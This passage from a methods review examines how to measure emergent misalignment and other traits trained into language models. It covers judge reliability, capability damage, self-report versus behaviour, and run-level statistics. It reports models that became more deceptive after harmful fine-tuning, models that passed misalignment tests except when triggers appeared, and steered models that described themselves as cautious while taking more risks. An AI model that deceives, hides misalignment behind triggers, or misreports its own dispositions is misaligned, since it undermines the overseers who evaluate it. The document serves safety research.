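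$$\Delta_b = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

The average over all behaviours was 0.233 for the models trained on harmful data and −0.023 for the controls. The effect therefore came mostly from the content of the answers, not from fine-tuning on those prompts. Values for individual models ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B.

The formula adds another denominator. Deception rose by 12.3 percentage points in Gemma-4-31B and 23.7 points in Llama-3.3-70B, but the scaled shifts are nearly equal, at 0.425 and 0.446, because Gemma started at 70% and had less room to rise. Domingues and colleagues also publish the unscaled figures.

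The ranking of the models was stable across judges and thresholds. Two judges, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4.1 mini, scored each reply, and both put the eight models in the same order. Across fifteen combinations of thresholds, no model moved by more than one place. Coherence fell after training, with the largest drop, 26.5 percentage points, in Qwen3-8B, but the pattern of results was the same when the comparison included only items scored both before and after training. Each model was trained only once per data set, so none of these checks accounts for chance differences between training runs.

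The two judges probably share some mistakes, because they agreed more with each other (a kappa of 0.80) than with a human annotator (about 0.6). The human-labelled replies included many hard cases, but these don't seem to explain the lower agreement with the human, since reweighting the replies to match the full collection lowered it further for every judge considered, although that estimate is imprecise. Agreement with the human was lowest for weapons (0.30 for both judges) and deception (0.44 and 0.36), based on about 22 replies per behaviour. Deception also shifted more than any other behaviour in nine of the 13 data sets, so one of the benchmark's most prominent results depends on some of its least reliable judgements.

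Domingues and colleagues compared these profiles with the usual single rate from eight open questions. The rate tracked the average shift well (rank correlation 0.84), but it often hid which behaviours had changed. Two fine-tuned models with identical rates typically differed by 0.28 on the behaviour where they differed most (the median over 1,317 pairs), four times what resampling the test items would produce. The models trained on insecure code had an average rate of zero on the eight questions, although their discrimination score had shifted by 0.18.

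A forced choice about deception and a free-text rate for general misalignment could therefore give different results because they measure different behaviours, even if the answer format had no effect. EMERGE could help separate the effect of behaviour from the effect of format, since it includes lettered choices and two ways of comparing the likelihoods of fixed answers, as well as free text. But Domingues and colleagues report only the free-text results, so the formats can't yet be compared on this benchmark.

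### Replies that only look misaligned

Judges can also count the wrong kind of reply. In the LessWrong essay *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, Hao and Andrews (2026) argue that the usual scoring detects emergent misalignment too often. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on ordinary data sets, including finance questions, customer support and fiction, and the usual scoring detected emergent misalignment in several of the resulting models. They read the replies and found that many didn't fit the term.

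The fiction model, for example, answered a serious question about scuba diving with rambling, story-like prose. Models trained to produce structured output answered ordinary questions with database queries or formatted data. A customer-support model said it was safe to put a metal rod into one hole of an electrical outlet, which Hao and Andrews attribute to lost knowledge. They argue that only a general shift towards a misaligned character should count, not the spread of the training data's topic or style to other questions.

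They gave the judge a description of the training data and told it to look only for that general shift. The rates fell, leaving what they call trace amounts for the finance and fiction models on some types of question. However, a judge given this description may attribute some replies to the training data and leave out ones it would otherwise count.

One of the researchers behind the original work replied in a comment on the essay that he had checked the judge's instructions by hand for GPT-4o, and that the judge's "code" option was meant to catch this sort of reply from models trained on code. He considered the overcount a minor problem for showing that emergent misalignment exists, even if it turned 5% into 15%. He agreed that ruling out the overcount is crucial for claims that one model has more emergent misalignment than another.

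### Damage that passes for a trait

Training a trait into a model can damage more than its knowledge. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026) tested published models that others had deliberately given traits, including characters, hidden loyalties and emergent misalignment. Most kept their scores on the MMLU exam but followed instructions less well and had less consistent preferences than their starting models. Training one model to defer to users reduced how often it used its reasoning format correctly from 100% to 56%.

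Some models also repeated their training material. Of 18,584 replies from one group, 15.2% mentioned a fictional AI system or laboratory from the training documents. The team examined 300 of these and found that 41% had nothing to do with the prompt. A judge could count such a reply as evidence of a trait when the model was only reciting a document.

Damage to a model can affect both its free-text and its forced-choice answers. A model that follows instructions poorly may write less coherent prose and also ignore the content of lettered options, so agreement between the two formats doesn't prove that the model has the trait. Arcadia Alignment's measure of consistent preferences is based on choices between pairs of outcomes, so part of the drop in that measure could come from a reduced ability to answer in that format.

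Several readers thought the team overstated its case. One pointed out that the losses on MMLU were small and that a model trained to be poetic should be expected to follow precise instructions less well. A developer of the models with the reasoning problem explained that the training had deliberately left out reasoning, which probably caused the failure, and that the developers' main results used other models.

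EMERGE suggests that damage to a model's capabilities explains only a small part of emergent misalignment. Six of its eight models stayed within 1.7 percentage points of their original scores on three capability tests. Ministral-3-14B lost 6.7 points and had the largest shift, so damage may explain some of that shift, but Gemma-3-4B lost 5.9 points and shifted only moderately. Lost knowledge is most likely to look like a trait when behaviours are scored against a reference answer. For those behaviours, the shift was 0.28 higher after harmful training than in the controls, although the two groups' capability scores differed by only 1.5 points.

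Those controls were trained on ordinary good answers. Gupta and colleagues instead used harmless but strange data and found misalignment rates of about 5%. They note that another study reported 4.01% for a model trained on deliberately bad code. A low rate after harmful training may therefore reflect how unusual the data were, although these are rates after training, not changes from the starting model.

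### Does either readout predict what a model does?

Even a perfect judge would only measure what a model writes. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* tested whether a change in what models say about risk comes with a change in the risks they take. The researchers added steering vectors to the internal activity of four models, without fine-tuning them, and used the same vector during questionnaires and tasks.

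They measured self-report with a general personality questionnaire and another about willingness to take specific risks, and behaviour with two games from psychology. In one, the player turns over cards for points until deciding to stop or hitting a losing card. In the other, each pump of a balloon earns more money, but the balloon may burst. They counted an effect only if it was clearly larger than the effect of random vectors.

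Vectors built from descriptions of daring people changed self-report in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire, but changed behaviour in none of the 40 combinations of method, model and game. Vectors built from a model's own choices in a game changed behaviour in all 16 combinations but had little effect on self-report.

Vectors built from instructions to take or avoid risks in a particular game often changed both how a model described itself and how it behaved. Much of their effect on behaviour came from surface cues, such as a tendency to pick larger numbers. Removing these cues left only 32% of that effect. Combining vectors could also make a model describe itself as cautious while taking more risks, or the reverse.

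These results are a reason not to use a questionnaire to predict behaviour. They don't show that free text is better than forced choice, because the researchers measured both self-report and behaviour from the probabilities of fixed answers. The games also involved single decisions rather than long tasks. The self-descriptions of Betley and colleagues' risk-seeking models suggest that fine-tuning may link self-report and behaviour more closely than steering does.

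The games also don't give a true measure of a general taste for risk, because vectors built from choices in one game kept only 7% of their effect in the other. A model could take more risks with cards without taking more with balloons, so a questionnaire that predicted its behaviour in one game would not predict it in the other.

How well free text predicts action also depends on the prompt. When a user asks an assistant what to do with their savings, the written advice is the behaviour that matters, and a judge can score it directly. But if a researcher asks the assistant how daring it is, the answer is a self-report, whether the model writes a paragraph or picks a letter.

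## How can an experiment separate a trained disposition from a format effect?

An experiment can separate a trained disposition from a format effect by comparing the starting model, a control model fine-tuned without the trait, and a model fine-tuned to have the trait. The researcher asks all three the same questions, once in free text and once as a forced choice with the options in both orders. The control shows how much fine-tuning without the trait changes the answers in each format, and using both formats shows whether the trait appears in more than one.

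Existing studies have used parts of this design. Haseeb and Tahir used both readouts on the same fine-tuned models but did not report how far their control moved from the starting model. Domingues and colleagues trained controls on the same prompts but reported only free-text results.

### The estimate and its control

The test questions should cover subjects and situations absent from the training data, because a model trained on risky bets may otherwise just repeat what it learned about those bets. The researcher should also fix the questions before seeing any results. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original study of emergent misalignment found a misalignment rate of 20% on eight questions that the researchers picked afterwards for their interesting answers, but only 6% on 48 questions registered in advance.

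For each readout, let $Y$ be a model's average score over the questions. The estimated effect of the trait, $E$, is the trait fine-tune's change minus the control fine-tune's change:

$$E = (Y_{\text{trait}} - Y_{\text{start}}) - (Y_{\text{control}} - Y_{\text{start}}) = Y_{\text{trait}} - Y_{\text{control}}$$

The starting model's score cancels out, so an error in measuring it does not affect $E$. The researcher still needs that score to see how far the control moved, and whether the starting model was already near the top or bottom of the scale.

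*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) defines the effect of any change to training as the expected outcome with the change minus the expected outcome without it. Schreiber and Goldstein likewise define emergent misalignment as the difference between a model trained on insecure code and one trained on secure code, because any narrow fine-tuning can make a model less aligned.

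The size of the estimate depends on the control. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained two small models on ordinary instructions with answers written by people. Every trained model complied with more harmful requests than its starting model. When they trained Llama-3.2-1B on its own answers to the same instructions, compliance rose far less, and on one data set it fell at first. A control trained on its own answers therefore corrects for the mechanics of training but not for the effect of new material. A better control uses the same prompts as the trait data, with answers that are just as new to the model but lack the trait.

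### A worked case

Suppose a researcher trains a taste for risk into a model and gets these invented results:

| Readout | Starting model | Control | Trait fine-tune | Raw change | Effect of the trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of the risky option | −1.0 | −0.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Risky advice in free text | 5% | 6% | 24% | 19 points | 18 points |

The odds of the risky option in the forced choice nearly tripled after training ($e^{1.0} \approx 2.7$), but the control's odds more than doubled without any risky training data. The trait added only another 22% ($e^{0.2} \approx 1.22$), so the raw change overstates its effect on the forced choice. In free text, however, the model gives risky advice four times as often as the control, and a reader who saw only the figure of 0.2 would wrongly conclude that the training had hardly worked.

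The free-text figures show the trait clearly, but they too can mislead if read alone. A reader might wrongly assume that the model would also pick the risky option from a menu, or that a quick forced-choice test could track the trait through later training.

The two effects are on different scales, but they can be roughly compared in log-odds. The odds of risky advice are 0.064 for the control and 0.316 for the trait fine-tune, a log-odds difference of about 1.6. The difference in the forced choice is 0.2.

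### What each outcome could mean

Each of the two readouts can show an effect of the trait or not, so there are four possible outcomes. A readout counts as negative only if its interval excludes the smallest effect that would matter, which the researcher should choose in advance.

#### Both readouts show the trait

If both readouts moved, the model has probably acquired the disposition, but damage from training could also have moved them. A control trained on ordinary answers doesn't rule this out if the trait data were much stranger than the control's. To check, researchers can compare the risk-seeking model with one trained towards the opposite trait, such as extreme caution, on equally unusual data. Damage would move both models in the same direction, while the trained traits would move them in opposite directions.

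The test questions may also have been too similar to the training data. If so, the effect should weaken in both formats as the questions become less similar to that data.

Haseeb and Tahir's models belong here, and an opposite-trait model would help show how much of their shift came from the bad advice.

#### Only the forced choice shows the trait

The readout may have created the effect, through a drop in the total probability of the answer options or a change in the bias towards one letter. The researcher can first check for both in the saved probabilities, by looking at the trait option's probability before rescaling and comparing the two option orders. The four layouts that separate letters from positions provide a stricter test.

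If the effect survives, it may still be too weak to appear in a sample of free text. The researcher can collect more replies or measure the likelihood of natural ones, but a likelihood test can also be too noisy. In three groups of Qwen runs in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, the results for open questions varied 3.7 to 8.9 times as much between pairs of runs as the preference margin did. That was enough to hide an effect as large as the one in the margin.

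A third explanation is that the model leans towards risk only when it has to choose. The researcher can test this by asking for a clear recommendation in free text without listing any options. If the model leans towards risk here too, the demand to choose brought out the trait. If it doesn't, the effect probably depends on the list of options or the letters that label them.

#### Only free text shows the trait

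The worked case comes close to this outcome. Both fine-tuned models moved towards log-odds of zero, as a model would if it ignored what the options say. Fine-tuning may have weakened the link between the content of the options and the letter the model chooses.

Neutral questions with known answers can test whether fine-tuning has weakened the link between a model's answer letters and the content of the options. If the log-odds of the right answer fall from 3.0 in the starting model to 0.6 in both fine-tuned models, the letters reflect the content only a fifth as strongly. The same loss would move the control's score on risk questions from −1.0 to −0.2 with no change in its attitude to risk. If the loss affects risk questions equally, the trait's measured effect of 0.2 would have been 1.0 at the original strength. Scoring the wording of the options instead of their letters could then recover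 the effect. Position lock can also hide a trait if the researcher samples letters instead of reading probabilities.

Alternatively, the trained model may show the trait in ways the list leaves out, such as suggesting a bigger bet or no longer warning about losses. The researcher should read the risky replies and add their most common recommendations to the list. If the trained model picks these more often than the control does, the original options hid the effect.

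The judge may also be wrong, for example by counting a change in style, or phrases recited from the training data, as risky advice. People who don't know which model wrote each reply can check this by scoring a sample. If they find no difference between the trait fine-tune and the control, the free-text effect is an artefact of the judge's scoring.

#### Neither readout shows the trait

The researcher should first check whether the training worked by giving the model new questions in the same format and on the same subject as the training data. If the trait is missing there too, the model hasn't learned it.

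Training may also have stopped too early. Schreiber and Goldstein tested models at intervals over about 40 training steps. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, misalignment stayed near zero up to step 8, when the model had already learned 93% of the skill of writing insecure code. In one run of Qwen3-30B-Base, misalignment became significant only after step 32. Good performance on the training task doesn't show that a broader trait has had time to develop, so the researcher should test later checkpoints.

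If the trait appears in the training format but not elsewhere, it may depend on a cue. Domingues and colleagues cite work by Dubiński and colleagues in which some models passed standard tests for misalignment but failed when the prompt contained certain triggers. The next test is to add features of the training data, such as a system prompt or a request for code, to the test prompts one at a time.

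Finally, both fine-tunes may have moved equally towards the trait, leaving no difference between their scores. Comparing each with the starting model would show this. It could happen if the model that wrote the control data already had the trait and passed it on through subliminal learning. Training a new control on data from a different source would test this explanation.

### Why training runs are the units

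The worked case has one control and one trait fine-tune, which is enough for a claim about those two models. A claim that a training method produces a trait applies to every model the method could produce. These models differ because each training run depends on a random seed, a number that sets things like the order of the examples. Using more prompts or samples measures one model more precisely but doesn't show how a model trained with another seed would turn out.

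The differences between runs can be large. Fraser and colleagues trained each of their models with five seeds. In the most extreme case, the model fulfilled 73% of harmful requests with one seed and 82% with another, although some of that gap came from randomness in the replies.

The seed can also affect how well a model follows an answer format. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on the same questions. In the second run, 41% of the replies lacked the final answer line specified in the prompt, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two. The language of the reasoning hardly varied between runs, so some behaviours depend much less on the seed than others.

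Schreiber and Goldstein trained twelve open models on insecure and secure code, with two seeds each, and collected 720 sentence completions from each trained model. Emergent misalignment was significant with both seeds in two models and with only one seed in three others. For Llama-3.1-70B, the gap between the insecure and secure versions was 0.99 points on a ten-point scale with one seed (not significant) and 2.06 with the other (significant), so a study with a single seed could have reported either result.

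Repeated fine-tuning runs are still uncommon in this field. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), which used three seeds to measure how much models' cognitive biases vary, attributes this to the cost of fine-tuning large models.

#### The error from pooling answers

Treating every answer as an independent observation makes the interval too narrow, because answers from one run share whatever that run happened to learn. Didenko and colleagues give the standard correction, the design effect. For $m$ answers per run with a correlation of $\rho$ between answers from the same run, it is

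$$\text{DEFF} = 1 + \rho(m - 1)$$

Suppose five runs give 4,000 answers each, and 24% of the answers are risky. If the true rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of about 4.3 percentage points, $\rho$ is only 0.01. But the design effect is about 41, so the 20,000 answers carry as much information as 488 independent ones. Doubling the number of answers per run would raise that figure only to about 494, while doubling the number of runs would raise it to about 976.

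Recent guidance on evaluation statistics mostly addresses comparisons between finished models. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a sample from a larger population of questions. *New Report*, from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the larger population, where the estimate has a wider uncertainty interval. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, extends Miller's approach to several models. This method treats the models as fixed and only the questions as a sample, which suits a comparison of released models, but an evaluation of a training method also has to treat the training runs as a sample.

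Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, defines the unit more generally as the level at which the experiment draws its conditions afresh, and recommends reducing each independent run to one number before calculating anything else as a safe default. Checkpoints don't add units, and *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) treats all checkpoints from one run as repeated measurements of that run.

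#### An interval over runs

The researcher trains the trait and control fine-tunes in pairs, with the same seed for both. For each run, they average over samples, option orders and questions to get one score per readout. Subtracting the control's score from the trait fine-tune's gives one difference per pair. For $n$ pairs, with a mean difference $\bar{d}$ and a standard deviation $s$, the 95% interval is

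$$\bar{d} \pm t_{n-1} \times \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The multiplier $t_{n-1}$ allows for the small number of pairs. It is 2.78 for five pairs and 2.26 for ten.

Suppose the figures in the worked case are averages over five pairs:

| Readout | Differences in the five pairs | Mean | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice, log-odds | 0.5, −0.1, 0.3, 0.4, −0.1 | 0.2 | −0.15 to 0.55 |
| Free text, percentage points | 15, 20, 22, 14, 19 | 18 | 13.8 to 22.2 |

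The free-text effect is clear. The forced-choice interval includes both zero and a 73% increase in the odds of the risky option, so the researcher can't yet conclude that there is no effect in that format. A clear effect in only one format also doesn't prove that the effect differs between formats. To test that, the researcher should express both effects in log-odds, subtract one from the other within each pair of runs, and calculate an interval for the difference.

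With so few pairs, the interval is reliable only if the differences are roughly normally distributed. A sign-flip test makes the weaker assumption that, if the trait data had no effect, each difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative. The researcher tries every combination of signs and counts how many give a mean at least as far from zero as the observed mean. *Information Limits of Replay-Free Recurrent State Migration* (2026) reports both calculations for five seeds, which give 32 combinations. Even when all five differences have the same sign, as in the free-text example, the two-sided $p$-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. A $p$-value below 0.05 requires at least six pairs.

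Krishnamachari recommends at least ten runs, but small effects can require many more. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated that they would need about 11 runs of each version for a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 6.3 points, and about 40 for a difference of 3.2 points. They didn't have the resources for either. These numbers are rough because their estimate of the variation between runs comes from only three runs. A researcher who can do only one run can still report a difference between two particular models, with an interval calculated over questions.

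Repeated runs from one starting model don't show that the method works on others. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) trained models from scratch with different seeds and fine-tuned each one several times. In a random sample of 43 starting models with ten fine-tunes each, the pretraining seed explained 73.6% of the variation in how well the fine-tuning generalised. These models were small enough to train hundreds of times, so the share may differ for large ones. To support a claim about starting models in general, the researcher has to repeat the whole comparison on several of them and treat each starting model as the unit of analysis.

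### What a report should state

Official guidance doesn't yet cover this kind of test. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), written by an international network of public bodies for outside evaluators, excludes tests of propensity. Its advice to define what a test measures in advance, and to check automatic scoring against human judgement, still applies. A report on a trained disposition should state:

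- the disposition, the main readout and the smallest effect that would matter, all fixed before the test;
- the starting model, the trait data and the control data, including how the two data sets differ;
- the test questions, how they differ from the training data, and the exact prompts;
- the scores of all three models on both readouts, not only the differences;
- the forced-choice results for each order, with the option mass and the method of averaging;
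- the judge, its instructions and thresholds, the treatment of refusals and incoherent replies, and its agreement with people;
- the number of training runs and starting models, the result of each run, and the unit behind every interval;
- the results on neutral questions with known answers, by letter and by wording;
- any readout or training run that did not show the trait.
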